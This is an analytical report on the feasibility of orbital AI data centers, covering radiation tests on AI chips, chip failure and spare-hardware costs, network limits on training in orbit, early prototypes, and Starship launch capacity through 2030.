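The best public evidence that ordinary AI chips can survive in orbit comes from Google. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of Trillium, one of Google's TPU AI chips, in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The chip and its host server ran at full power, with programs that stressed the memory and processor and a program that ran a complete language model.

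Google researchers estimated that a chip behind 10 mm of aluminum would receive about 150 rad a year in a sun-synchronous low orbit, or 750 rad over five years. The chip's high-bandwidth memory began to show irregularities after 2,000 rad, almost three times the five-year dose. One chip received 15,000 rad, 20 times the five-year dose, without any permanent failure from accumulated damage. According to Forethought, NASA exposed Nvidia GPUs to 6,000 rad and also found no permanent failures. These results contradict Tom's Hardware's claim that unhardened chips cannot survive in space.

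Temporary errors were much more common. The table converts Google's measurements into yearly rates at 150 rad a year. Its last column assumes a satellite with 72 equally sensitive chips. That is the number of GPUs in Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy, which is due to launch in 2027, according to *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit* (Udinmwen, 2026).

| Error | Average dose per error | Errors per chip each year | Errors per 72-chip satellite each year |
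|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | 17 rad | 9 | 635 |
| Memory error that the chip detects but cannot correct | 44 rad | 3.4 | 245 |
| Chip crash | 5,000 rad | 0.03 | 2 |

Google calculates that a chip answering one request a second would give a wrong result about once in 3 million requests. That rate is probably acceptable for a chatbot, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training needs more study. Silent errors are hard to trace even on Earth. Salpekar and colleagues linked 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven servers, after investigations that took hours to days. Removing the bad servers solves the problem on the ground, but radiation in orbit can cause an error in any chip.

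Detected memory errors may be more frequent than some forecasts assume. Forethought expects 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable errors per GPU each year, while Google's measurements imply 3.4 for its TPU, at least 30 times as many. Differences between the chips could account for some of that gap. Newer chips may also be more prone to these errors. *Leto* cites a study in which uncorrectable errors were 3.2 times as frequent on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100, possibly because the H100 has more memory.

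The host server crashed too, about once per 450 rad because of its processor and once per 400 rad because of its memory. Together, at 150 rad a year, these faults would crash a server about every 17 months. An automatic restart can bring the server back, as long as the equipment that triggers it keeps working.

Altitude affects all of these rates. Forethought estimates that trapped protons, the main source of radiation in these orbits, become about ten times as intense with every 300 km of altitude. At AI1's planned altitude of 600 km, the dose would therefore be about 220 rad a year, or 1,100 over five years, still below the level at which Google's memory showed problems. At 800 km it would be 1,000 to 2,000 rad a year, and the memory could reach that level in one or two years.

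SpaceX's licence allows orbits up to 1,002 km, where satellites would need much thicker shielding. Forethought estimates that launching a 20 mm aluminum shell at $500 per kilogram would cost about $200,000. That is manageable compared with $9 million for the chips inside, but the shell would weigh 400 kg.

Google's test also could not show how radiation, heat and wear combine over years of operation, because at the highest beam setting a chip receives five years' worth of radiation in 45 seconds. Only one chip received the maximum dose. The published results do not mention latch-up, and a proton beam does not reproduce the heavier cosmic-ray particles that are more likely to cause it.

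### Results from orbit

Starcloud's first satellite could fill some of these gaps. It carries an Nvidia H100, and its main purpose is to test whether a powerful GPU can run reliably despite vacuum, radiation and repeated heating and cooling, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. The H100 has run AI models in orbit, but Starcloud does not appear to have published the chip's error rate or uptime.

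Google launched a test satellite with four TPUs on 1 October 2026 and hopes to operate it for a year. Rojas reports that Google shook it on all three axes before launch to imitate the rocket's vibration. Cooling is limited, so the chips will run for only 15 minutes at a time. The short runs should be a good test of heating and cooling, but they won't show how well the chips withstand continuous use.

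Four chips are also too few to measure a failure rate. If 9% of TPUs failed each year, all four would still have a 69% chance of surviving the first year. Even at 20%, the chance would be 41%. A year without failures would show that the design can work, but it would be little evidence of how many chips a fleet of thousands of satellites would lose.

### How much capacity would be lost?

Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail permanently each year. After five years, 0.91⁵, or about 62%, of the original capacity remains, and the solar panels, radiators and launch weight that supported the other 38% are wasted. Forethought therefore adds 38% to the cost of launch and all hardware except the computers, and in places rounds this to 40%.

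The 9% comes from Meta's Llama 3 cluster. It is about half the 17% that results from counting every interruption as a dead chip, but higher than the 3 to 6% that Nishball and colleagues give. Forethought writes in one passage that the 9% includes latch-up and mechanical failures, but in another that its model leaves out chips lost to radiation. Since the 9% comes from a data center on Earth, Forethought in effect assumes that chips fail no faster in space.

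The 38% is also only a rough guide to how much extra hardware an operator needs. Failures spread over five years leave average capacity at about 80%, so launching 25% more hardware at the start would deliver the same total computing as if nothing had failed. An operator that needed full capacity on the last day would have to launch 60% more.

| Chips lost each year | Basis | Capacity left after five years | Extra needed for the same five-year total | Extra needed for full capacity at the end |
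|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Low estimate, Nishball and colleagues | 86% | 8% | 16% |
| 6% | High estimate, Nishball and colleagues | 73% | 16% | 36% |
| 9% | Forethought | 62% | 25% | 60% |
| 17% | Every Llama 3 interruption counted as a dead chip | 39% | 54% | 154% |

Nishball and colleagues instead assume that an operator in orbit needs 20% more GPUs as spares and that radiation makes the hardware unavailable 5% of the time. Together, these assumptions raise the cost of each hour of computing by 26% (1.20 / 0.95 = 1.26). For data centers on the ground, the researchers add 5%, for spares alone.

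The 20% allowance for spare GPUs looks low. It would maintain full capacity for five years only if no more than 3.6% of GPUs failed each year, which is near the bottom of the paper's range of failure rates.

Their 5% allowance for radiation downtime, about 18 days a year, looks high by comparison. If each of the 245 memory errors in the example above stopped all 72 chips for 11 minutes, the typical interval between automatic retries on Lablup's cluster, the satellite would lose about 0.5% of its time. A solar storm or a slower recovery could raise that figure.

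### Ways to live without a repair crew

SpaceX has shown that it can renew a large fleet by replacing Starlink satellites after about five years, but it has not done so with satellites that each carry millions of dollars' worth of chips. A few failed GPUs would not be a reason to discard a satellite. At a GPU failure rate of 9% a year, a satellite that started with 72 GPUs would still have about 45 after five years, provided that shared parts such as the pumps and power supply kept working. A fault in one of those parts could disable every chip at once.

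**Carrying spares.** Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the simplest way to handle failed chips is to carry extra hardware. They call replacing failed TPUs, as technicians do on Earth, "obviously impracticable in space". Operators on the ground routinely use spares, but nobody has shown how well they work in a large orbital fleet.

Whether to carry spare chips depends on what the rest of the satellite costs. At 2026 prices, Nishball and colleagues estimate that a satellite and its launch cost $3.1 million, and the computers on board about $1 million. Spare chips, switched off until needed, would be a cheap way to keep the expensive solar panels and radiators in use. In Forethought's scenario with launch at $100 per kilogram, the computers cost almost four times as much as everything else, so it would make more sense to let some panels go unused than to carry spares.

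Some of those panels might not go to waste. Forethought expects cheap solar cells to lose 8% of their output a year, so it sizes the array about 50% larger at launch to compensate. If 9% of the chips also fail each year, demand for power falls almost as fast as supply, and the operator could launch a smaller array. Forethought mentions this saving but does not include it in its model.

**Testing before launch.** Data from ordinary clusters suggest that SpaceX's plan to weed out weak chips on the ground could prevent many failures. *AIReSim* (2026), which describes a simulator for planning repairs and spares, cites research showing that recurring faults in particular machines are far more common than random ones. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job.

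The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a GPU cluster whose daily failure rate fell from 2% to 0.1% after engineers dealt with recurring faults. It also notes that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair. That makes repair on Earth a little less valuable than Altman's comparison suggests.

But engineers achieved that improvement on a cluster they could reach. SpaceX would have to find the weak chips before launch, and no test on the ground can find damage that the launch causes. The testing should be affordable. Nishball and colleagues budget about $10,500 for it on a 16-GPU satellite, or 1% of the cost of the computers.

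Nishball and colleagues assume that better robotics will let satellites launched in 2032 or later last ten years instead of five. Forethought expects replacing chips in orbit to remain impractical for the foreseeable future. Neither cites a robot that has replaced a processor on a satellite.

Cost would be a problem even if the robots worked. At Forethought's prices, the computers on AI1 would cost about $3.1 million, and losing 38% of them would waste about $1.2 million. To be worthwhile, a repair visit would have to cost less than that, including the new chips, and a later visit would recover less of the loss.

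AI chips lose value quickly because newer ones do far more work for the same power. Forethought treats five years as their useful life, so an operator loses little when a chip fails in its fifth year. This helps the case for orbital data centers less than it seems, because a company on Earth can choose whether to keep or replace its old chips.

### A surcharge large enough to matter

Being unable to repair chips in orbit makes a space data center more expensive but doesn't rule it out. The added cost depends partly on who pays for replacement chips on Earth. Forethought assumes that a ground operator has to buy as many replacements as an orbital one, so it counts only the wasted solar panels, radiators and launch as extra costs of orbit. In its $100 scenario, these come to about $2.6 billion of the $35.0 billion total per gigawatt.

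Nishball and colleagues apply their 26% to the whole cost, including the chips. They allow only about $15,800 for servicing a 16-GPU cluster on the ground, or 1.6% of its price. If that buys a service contract that covers failed GPUs, an operator on Earth gets most replacements almost free, while an operator in orbit has to buy spares.

The choice between these methods can change which option is cheaper. Using its own allowance, Forethought finds that at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, a data center in orbit costs 7% less than one on the grid. If its calculation instead used the allowances from Nishball and colleagues, 26% in orbit and 5% on the ground, the data center would cost $40.9 billion in orbit and $39.5 billion on the grid, making orbit about 4% more expensive. If chips failed much faster in orbit than on Earth, that gap would widen, and cheaper rockets could do little to narrow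 it because most of the money goes on the chips.

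## What AI work could satellites do?

Satellites are better suited to running finished AI models than to training large new ones. A satellite the size of AI1 could hold a large model and answer requests on its own. Training spreads one job over thousands of racks that constantly exchange data. Today's laser links between satellites are far too slow for that, and cheaper launches would not solve this problem.

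### Why training needs a fast network

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest models have a trillion or more. Van Berkel modeled the training of a trillion-parameter model on 8,000 racks, which together use about 1 GW. Each rack holds a copy of the model, processes a different share of a batch of text, and calculates how every parameter should change. The racks must then average their results before the next step so that all the copies stay identical.

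By van Berkel's figures, the averaging sends about 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 terabytes (TB) in total, from one half of the network to the other. The calculations before the averaging take only about 3 milliseconds for a batch of a million tokens. If the transfer takes much longer than that, the chips sit idle.

Cables on the ground can carry 28,800 TB a second between the two halves. For orbit, van Berkel assumed one satellite per rack and laser links like Starlink's, which carry 100 gigabits per second (Gbps). He arranged the satellites either in a flat grid, where each has four neighbors, or in a cube, where each has six. The table also includes the 10 terabit per second (Tbps) links that Google hopes to build.

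| Network of 8,000 racks or satellites | Capacity between the two halves | Time to move 12 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Data center on the ground | 28,800 TB/s | 0.4 milliseconds |
| Cube, 100 Gbps links | 10 TB/s | 1.2 seconds |
| Flat grid, 100 Gbps links | 2.25 TB/s | 5.3 seconds |
| Cube, 10 Tbps links | 1,000 TB/s | 12 milliseconds |
| Flat grid, 10 Tbps links | 225 TB/s | 53 milliseconds |

The usual averaging methods would send the data across the middle of an orbital network two or three times, so the real times would be longer. Signals would also take 600 to 1,800 microseconds to cross the network, compared with about 4 on the ground.

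van Berkel concludes that training would cost more than 100 times as much in orbit. He thinks that for competitive training there, "even a 10-year horizon appears optimistic". He calls the factor of 100 a rough indication, and it is probably too high for large training runs. A batch of a million tokens gives each of the 8,000 racks only 125 tokens to work on. Meta used batches of up to 16 million tokens for Llama 3. With batches of that size, the racks would calculate for 48 milliseconds between exchanges, and each step would take about 26 times as long in the cube as on the ground, or 110 times as long in the flat grid.

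If the links also carried 10 Tbps and the data crossed the middle of the cube once, a step would take only about 1.2 times as long as on the ground. But nobody has built such links between satellites, and a cube of 8,000 satellites would need about 48,000 precisely aimed laser beams. Training methods that exchange data less often could also help. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call research on them promising, mainly as a way to cope with network faults.

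Inference needs much less communication. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes about a terabyte of memory, which fits on six GPUs with 192 gigabytes each. Those GPUs exchange data rapidly, but they can sit in the same rack. Van Berkel estimates that a handful of racks could run eight copies of such a model, and he considers it a reasonable goal to fit the work on one satellite. The network between satellites would then hardly matter.

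### Google's tight formation

Google wants its Suncatcher satellites to work together almost as closely as racks on the ground. It plans to fly them very close to each other because laser beams spread as they travel, so a distant receiver catches less light. According to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, a beam that has traveled 5,000 km covers a spot at least 190 m across, and a 10 cm telescope catches no more than 1.6 millionths of a watt. That is enough for an ordinary satellite link, but the fast equipment used in data centers needs about 150 times as much light.

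Halving the distance quadruples the light that reaches the telescope. Within about 300 km, enough light arrives to use 24 colors of infrared at once, each carrying 400 Gbps, for a total of 9.6 Tbps. At 320 m, the same telescope area could hold 16 small lenses, each with its own beam. In a bench test with off-the-shelf parts, Google sent 800 Gbps in each direction over a short distance through air. This is eight times the speed of a Starlink laser but well short of the target.

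Google's example formation has 81 satellites at an average altitude of 650 km, all within 1 km of the central one. Neighbors are 100 to 200 m apart. Their orbits differ slightly in shape but take the same time, so the satellites stay together without constant thrust. Each satellite drifts around the center and returns to its starting place in the formation after one lap of the Earth.

The Earth's equatorial bulge disturbs this pattern. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a small adjustment to the formation would keep the drift below 3 m/s a year for a satellite 1 km from the center, and thrusters could easily correct that much. Their simulation leaves out air resistance, which may affect each satellite differently. It also doesn't show what would happen if a satellite a hundred meters from its neighbors lost the ability to steer.

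If each of the 81 satellites carried one rack, together they would provide about 10 MW of computing. The largest training runs already use tens of megawatts, and van Berkel reports that their power use is growing 2.2-fold each year. A flat formation of 8,000 satellites with the same spacing would have a radius of almost 10 km.

One very large satellite would not need the laser links. In the 16 MW design by Gaalema and colleagues, copper wires carry 800 Gbps between panels half a meter apart. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues prefer many small satellites because a structure too big for one rocket would need assembly in space and have more trouble dodging debris.

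Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027 to test its TPU chips in space and a laser link between satellites. In October 2026 it launched one, built with the Earth-imaging company Planet, which can test the chips but not the link because there is no second satellite to connect to. A larger test is due in the first quarter of 2029 on a New Glenn rocket from Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company. Each satellite on that flight should have about as much computing capacity as a data center rack, according to EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026).

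### The link to the ground

A satellite in low orbit is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 7 minutes per pass, according to Nishball and colleagues. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, can usually reach a user at midday only through other satellites.

Nishball and colleagues estimate that these relays can add 30 to 80 milliseconds each way, or up to 160 for a request and its answer. Few chatbot users would notice, because chatbots often take longer than that to start replying. The delay matters more in a spoken conversation, and a program that makes 100 requests one after another would wait up to 16 extra seconds.

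SpaceX plans to use Starlink as the relay, which reaches the ground by radio. Radio passes through clouds. Lasers can carry more data, but clouds block them. The fastest laser link to the ground that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite is a NASA test that reached 200 Gbps in 2023. They think radio is enough for a pilot project.

A laser link's average speed is much lower than its peak. Turyshev assumes that a satellite has a station in view 20% of the time, that each station has a 50% chance of clear sky, and that the link loses 30% of its capacity to interruptions and overhead. A 100 Gbps link then averages 7 Gbps with one station, 13.1 with four and 13.9 with eight. Extra stations would probably help more than this, since spreading them around the world would also increase the time a satellite has one in view.

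Turyshev uses this to calculate the most data a satellite can exchange with the ground for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. With a 200 Gbps laser and four stations, the limit is 148 GB for a 100 kW satellite and 14.8 GB for a 1 MW one, because the larger satellite does more computing with the same link. He concludes that orbit is a poor fit for interactive services and those that rely heavily on data stored on Earth, and that long training runs with data loaded in advance would suit it better.

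This is compatible with van Berkel's preference for inference over training, because Turyshev's limit applies to traffic with the ground, while van Berkel finds the bottleneck between satellites. A large training run could easily stay within Turyshev's limit and still be impractical because of the bottleneck between satellites.

Text chat is interactive but uses very little data. Nishball and colleagues report that a B300 GPU can produce about 5,100 tokens a second and that their 16-GPU cluster draws 30.5 kW. At roughly 4 bytes per token, the cluster would produce about 40 megabytes of text per kilowatt-hour, less than a thousandth of the 148 GB limit. A satellite with AI1's average power would produce only about 10 megabits of text a second, which an ordinary home internet connection could carry. Prompts, images and video would add to this, but a chatbot also needs a connection that never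 drops, which is harder to provide.

| Type of work | Traffic between satellites | Traffic with the ground | Suitability for orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text requests that can wait, such as summarizing an archive | Little | Little | Good |
| Live chat with a model that fits on one satellite | Little, apart from relaying | Little, but needs a constant connection | Good with relays |
| Training a large model on thousands of satellites | Very heavy | Little once the data is on board | Poor with today's links |
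| Services that constantly read and write large files on Earth | Varies | Heavy | Poor |

### Data from space and users on Earth

The best early use of computers in orbit may be to process data that satellites collect. A satellite that photographs forests could check its own images for fires and send down a location instead of thousands of images. This saves capacity on the link to the ground, and the warning can arrive sooner. The onboard computer can be worth using even if it costs more than one on Earth, because a data center on Earth would have to wait for the images.

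Turyshev also sees a plausible early market in adding computers to communications satellites. The network's owner has already paid for the antennas, ground stations and control staff, so the computer only has to cover its own extra cost. That advantage shrinks if the computing needs more ground stations or takes up link capacity that customers would otherwise pay for.

Serving users on Earth is much harder, because the satellite competes directly with data centers on the ground. Turyshev thinks this could work only if satellites are cheap to build and launch, last long, stay busy, and exchange little data with the ground. Musk's plan belongs mainly in this category. Starmind would use Starlink's network, but AI1 is a satellite built for computing rather than a relay satellite with an extra computer. Data collected in space also seems unlikely to occupy the 100 GW that SpaceX wants to add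 each year.

### What has run in orbit so far

The AI computers in orbit are tiny compared with data centers on Earth. Starcloud's first satellite, launched in November 2025, has a single working H100, which draws up to about 700 watts. Google's prototype can generate up to 1 kW, according to 郑, and runs its four TPUs only in short bursts.

On 30 October 2026, Google announced that its prototype satellite had answered its first prompt with a haiku about being in space. Google had loaded the model, Gemma 4, before launch. Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, called the haiku the first AI response from a data center TPU in orbit. Engineers also had the model write limericks and tested it on data about the satellite's surroundings.

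China's Three-Body constellation is larger, though its power is harder to compare. Even if each of its 12 satellites had a full 120 kW rack, which is very unlikely, the constellation would provide 1.4 MW.

| System | Computing hardware | Power | Share of a 1 GW data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud's first satellite | One working H100 | Up to 0.7 kW | Less than one millionth |
| Google's Suncatcher prototype | Four TPUs | Up to 1 kW, for short periods | One millionth |
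| Three-Body constellation | 12 satellites | Well under 1,400 kW | Well under 0.14% |

These systems show that ordinary AI models can run in orbit. They provide little evidence about whether a satellite can run a full rack continuously, since none has had to power or cool one. They also haven't served large numbers of paying users on Earth.

Investors are nevertheless funding larger attempts. In August 2026, Starcloud raised $250 million at a $2.3 billion valuation to run inference in orbit, with Nvidia among the investors (Dina, 2026, *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*). Dina thinks Starcloud's hardest task will be booking launches after SpaceX retires the Falcon 9 in 2028. SpaceX has its own rockets, so it could move ahead sooner. A single AI1 working as designed would have about 70 times the computing power of the Starcloud and Google satellites combined.

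## Could orbital computing reach a large scale by 2030?

Orbital computing probably won't reach a large scale by 2030. Putting even 1% of the world's data center capacity in orbit would take hundreds of Starship flights carrying only AI satellites. SpaceX flew Starship, the rocket Musk's plan depends on, only four times in the first eleven months of 2026. But it has reached orbit twice since Altman spoke, so his forecast looks less safe than it did in February.

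### What would count as "at scale"?

The decade in Altman's forecast could end with 2029 or 2030. The later date is a tougher test because it gives SpaceX an extra year.

Altman set no threshold for "at scale". *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal* (Fernholz, 2026) reports that xAI's head of compute bet his counterpart at Anthropic that 1% of global compute would be in orbit by 2028, which is a low bar. Forethought's test is more than 10% of additional capacity, which would probably require at least 2.5 GW of new satellites a year.

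The narrowest reading of "one percent of global compute" would count only the leading AI companies. 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* reports that OpenAI told investors in April that it planned to have 30 GW by 2030, and that Anthropic signed agreements for at least 14.8 GW in eleven months. The broadest reading would count every data center. Nishball and colleagues put capacity outside China at 89 GW in 2026 and at no more than 338 GW in 2030, while Forethought cites forecasts of perhaps 100 GW of new capacity by 2030.

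The table shows what 1% would require on each reading, using AI1's average power of 120 kW, its implied weight of 14 to 18 kg per kilowatt, and the 100 tons that the current Starship should carry.

| Measured against | Total | 1% of it | AI1 satellites | Full Starship loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan and Anthropic's agreements | 45 GW | 0.45 GW | 3,700 | 63–81 |
| Data centers outside China, 2026 | 89 GW | 0.9 GW | 7,400 | 125–160 |
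| The same, plus 100 GW of new building | 189 GW | 1.9 GW | 15,800 | 265–340 |
| High estimate for 2030 | 338 GW | 3.4 GW | 28,200 | 473–608 |

The 189 GW case seems the most reasonable one to use for 2030. It would take more AI1s than the roughly 11,000 Starlink satellites now in orbit. But power is only a proxy for computing. Satellites launched in 2029 would carry newer chips than the average data center, so they might provide 1% of the computing with somewhat less than 1% of the power.

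### Starship's record

SpaceX has flown Starship 15 times since 2023, and the first 13 flights were suborbital. On the 13th, on 24 July 2026, Starship released its first Starlink V3 satellites, according to *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact* (Boyle, 2026). After some tests, the satellites fell back and burned up because the rocket had not reached orbit.

Starship's Flight 14 reached orbit on 28 September. One of the booster's 33 engines shut down early, as did one of the six on the upper stage. Controllers debated for a few minutes whether to continue, then fired the upper stage's engines for another 19 seconds to enter orbit. The upper stage released 26 working V3 satellites at an altitude of 270 km. SpaceX had planned a ten-hour flight but ended it after a little more than three because of the engine trouble, according to Boyle (2026), in *SpaceX's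 Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*.

Flight 15 went better. It took off on 13 November, released another 26 satellites and circled the Earth 14 times. After 22.5 hours the ship flew back to Texas, where two mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it. SpaceX had never caught a ship before, as Boyle (2026) reported in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*.

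The booster diverted itself to the Gulf of Mexico minutes after launch instead of returning to the tower. Boyle attributes this to a fuel system alarm, whereas Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Catches a Starship*, writes that the guidance system detected that the booster was out of position. The two accounts may describe the same fault, and SpaceX was still looking for the cause.

SpaceX has recovered each stage of Starship, but never both on the same flight, and it has never flown an upper stage twice. It caught boosters on flights 5, 7 and 8, but has caught none since. It first reused a booster on flight 9, in May 2025, and lost it when the engines restarted for landing, according to Zafar's *Pressure Mounts On SpaceX After Starship Flight 9 Ends With Rocket Explosion*.

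Whether Starship can be reused cheaply will depend largely on its heat shield. The ship's underside reaches more than 1,400°C during reentry, and Musk has called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem" for Starship. Engineers were still assessing the caught ship's shield after the flight. NASA's space shuttles were also reusable, but the five of them returned from orbit only 133 times in 30 years, or four or five times a year in total.

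### What reuse does to the price

Forethought's estimates of Starship's launch cost follow from a short formula:

cost per kilogram = (booster price ÷ booster flights + ship price ÷ ship flights + operations) ÷ payload

If each stage flies ten times, a flight costs $6 million for the booster, $3 million for the ship and $5 million for operations. With a payload of 150 tons, that is $93 per kilogram, about a fifth of the $475 for a throwaway rocket. Flying each stage 25 times would save only another $42 per kilogram, so SpaceX does not need airline-like reliability to get most of the benefit.

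SpaceX does need to lose very few ships. If it lost 10% of them on each round of flights, they would average ten flights each. An average of 25 would require a loss rate of 4%. Falcon 9 boosters typically fly about 15 times, and the record is 33, but they never reach orbital speed and their return is much gentler than a ship's.

These prices also assume a mature rocket. With a payload of 100 tons, the cost would be $140 per kilogram if each stage flew ten times and $76 if each flew 25 times. If repairing the heat shield added $10 million to each flight, the $93 price would rise to $160.

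While selling its shares, SpaceX acknowledged that Starship might not be fully reusable soon and that it might have to discard a ship on every launch, according to Sizov (2026), in *Альтман і Маск полаялися в соцмережах через космічні ЦОДи*, a Ukrainian news report. A throwaway Starship could keep SpaceX in business but would not cut costs as much as Musk is betting on, according to *Starship’s path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX’s S-1* (2026). Both articles came out before the November catch, which makes full reuse more likely but doesn't yet demonstrate it.

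Throwing away ships would be a bigger problem for launch volume than for price. Even if SpaceX reused its boosters, it would have to build a new ship for every flight. According to Forethought, SpaceX eventually aims to build about one a day. At 180 tons per flight, a year's output would lift about 66,000 tons, or 3.7 to 4.7 GW of AI1 satellites, which is less than a twentieth of the 100 GW a year that SpaceX wants.

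### How much could Starship launch?

Launching a million tons a year would take about 6,700 flights of 150 tons each, or 18 a day. At 100 tons per flight, it would take 27 a day. At the end of 2026, SpaceX was making about one every seven weeks.

It also lacks permission to fly that often. US authorities have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, according to Canales (2026), in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that filed a petition in the licensing case, but Forethought gives the same number for the launch sites approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If all 145 flights carried only AI satellites, they could add this much computing each year:

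| Satellite weight | 100 tons per flight | 150 tons per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg/kW, Musk's memo | 1.5 GW | 2.2 GW |
| 14–18 kg/kW, AI1 | 0.8–1.0 GW | 1.2–1.6 GW |
| 40 kg/kW, Turyshev's representative case | 0.4 GW | 0.5 GW |

Even these totals may be too high. A rocket gets no help from the Earth's rotation when it launches into a dawn-dusk orbit, so it can carry less there than to an ordinary low orbit. The cargo bay could also fill up before the rocket reaches its weight limit. Starship carried 26 V3s on each of its last two flights. If it could fit only 26 AI1s, 145 launches would add 0.45 GW. But those were test flights, and SpaceX may not have tried to fill the bay.

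Companies are building far more than this on the ground. If they add 100 GW over four years, they will average 25 GW a year, and the high estimate for 2030 implies about 62 GW a year. A full year of approved Starship flights, each carrying 100 tons of AI1s, would equal 3 to 4% of the 25 GW and less than 2% of the 62 GW.

Developers plan to build 177 GW of gas generation specifically for data centers, according to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026). Many of those plants may never exist, but a tenth of the planned capacity would still exceed what Starship could launch in eight years at 145 flights a year, even if each flight carried 150 tons of satellites as light as Musk's.

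SpaceX is also building on the ground. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September that it aimed to have 5 to 10 GW of capacity on Earth by 2027, as Griessel (2026) reported in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*. Providing 5 GW in orbit would take about 42,000 AI1 satellites.

The limit of 145 is not permanent. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that launch approvals won't delay orbital data centers, because the current US administration favors the space industry. SpaceX is preparing a launch site in Florida and has announced another in Louisiana. But people who live nearby could oppose a large increase in flights, and a later administration might be less helpful.

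No other rocket is likely to fill the gap by 2030. China expects to first fly its Long March 9, designed to carry 150 tons, between 2030 and 2033. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tons, and the company has shelved its work on a reusable upper stage. Even if Starship becomes cheaper to launch, rivals such as Google and Starcloud may not benefit much. Fernholz cites economists at the consultancy Rational Futures, who argue that SpaceX will charge customers only slightly less than its best competitor does. If a New Glenn launch sold for $70 million, a Starship launch at the same price would cost customers $470 to $700 per kilogram, several times what SpaceX might pay to launch its own satellites.

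### Who else needs the rocket?

Starlink will compete with Starmind for launches. The V3 satellites are too big for SpaceX's Falcon rockets, so they have to launch on Starship. At 26 per flight, replacing the existing 11,000 satellites one for one would take more than 420 flights, or almost three years at the approved annual number of flights. SpaceX may need far fewer, since each V3 carries much more data than the satellite it replaces and future flights may hold more of them. But Starlink is the only SpaceX business with significant revenue, so the company has a strong reason to launch Starlink satellites first.

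NASA also needs Starship flights. It plans to test a Starship in orbit with its Orion capsule in 2027 and to land astronauts on the Moon with a version of Starship starting in 2028. That version must refuel in orbit to reach the Moon, so each landing will require extra launches to deliver propellant. SpaceX has not yet shown that it can transfer very cold propellant between ships in space, and testing this will also take flights.

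Sizov expects data center launches to come behind both. SpaceX could decide otherwise, especially if investors value it mainly for its AI plans. Forethought gives a reason for SpaceX to launch some AI satellites at a loss: doing so while no one else has a cheap heavy rocket could secure the market for years. A few early launches would serve that purpose, and launching hundreds would be expensive.

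### Could SpaceX build enough satellites?

Factories look like a smaller obstacle than launches, at least for the 1% yardstick. To put 15,800 AI1s in orbit between 2028 and 2030, SpaceX would have to build about 5,300 a year, compared with the roughly 2,500 Starlinks it launched in 2025. An AI1 is harder to build because each satellite has to handle far more power and heat, and Forethought warns that no mass-production line exists for such computers. But Forethought expects suppliers to catch up by the time launch is cheap enough.

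The industry could afford this, though it isn't clear that the money would be well spent. McCalip, the engineer behind the online cost calculator, told Fernholz that satellites cost almost $1,000 per kilogram to make. At that rate, 1.9 GW of AI1s would cost $26 billion to $34 billion, excluding chips. The computers would add about $48 billion at Forethought's prices, and launch would add another $6 billion to $8 billion if SpaceX reused only the booster. The total would be $80 billion to $90 billion. By comparison, Anthropic alone has signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion over the next decade or so.

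SpaceX's roadmap goes beyond the 1% yardstick, calling for production of almost 1 GW a year by the end of 2027. If SpaceX held that rate for the next three years and launched everything it made, it would have about 3 GW in orbit at the end of 2030, or 1.6% of 189 GW. Altman's forecast would look doubtful. But launching those satellites would take 420 to 540 full Starship flights, or 140 to 180 a year. SpaceX would need practically every launch now approved, starting in January 2028, leaving almost none for Starlink or NASA.

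### The forecasts

Forethought offers a slow case and a fast one, and says it is especially uncertain about both. In the slow case, SpaceX can't reuse Starship rapidly until mid-2030. By 2031 it has 18 ships, each needing six days between flights, so the fleet makes 1,095 launches that year and puts about 4 GW of computing into orbit. Orbital computing remains a negligible part of total computing until later in the 2030s.

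In the fast case, SpaceX achieves rapid reuse by 2027 and adds two factories by the end of that year. It has at least 48 ships by early 2028 and flies each one daily. Up to 100 GW is running in orbit by the end of 2030. The two cases differ so much mainly because 48 ships flying every day make 16 times as many flights as 18 ships flying every six days.

SpaceX met the fast case's first condition when Starship put V3 satellites into orbit in September. The other conditions look much harder to meet. SpaceX has never relaunched a Falcon booster in less than nine days, even though the booster doesn't have to survive reentry from orbit. Putting 100 GW of computing in orbit would take more than 27,000 flights if each carried as much computing power as the slow case assumes. The chip supply would probably fall short as well. The fast case is best treated as an upper limit.

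Forethought thinks orbital data centers probably won't hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030, though they could make up much of the new capacity added during the 2030s. Its forecast leaves out "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the economy, which could both speed up rocket engineering and increase demand for computing.

As a middle case, suppose Starship's flights triple every year, from four in 2026 to 12, 36 and 108, then reach the current limit of 145 in 2030. That would be much faster than the growth in Falcon launches, which rose by about 46% a year between 2020 and 2025, from about 25 to 165. Suppose also that from 2028 a third of the flights each carry 100 tons of AI1s.

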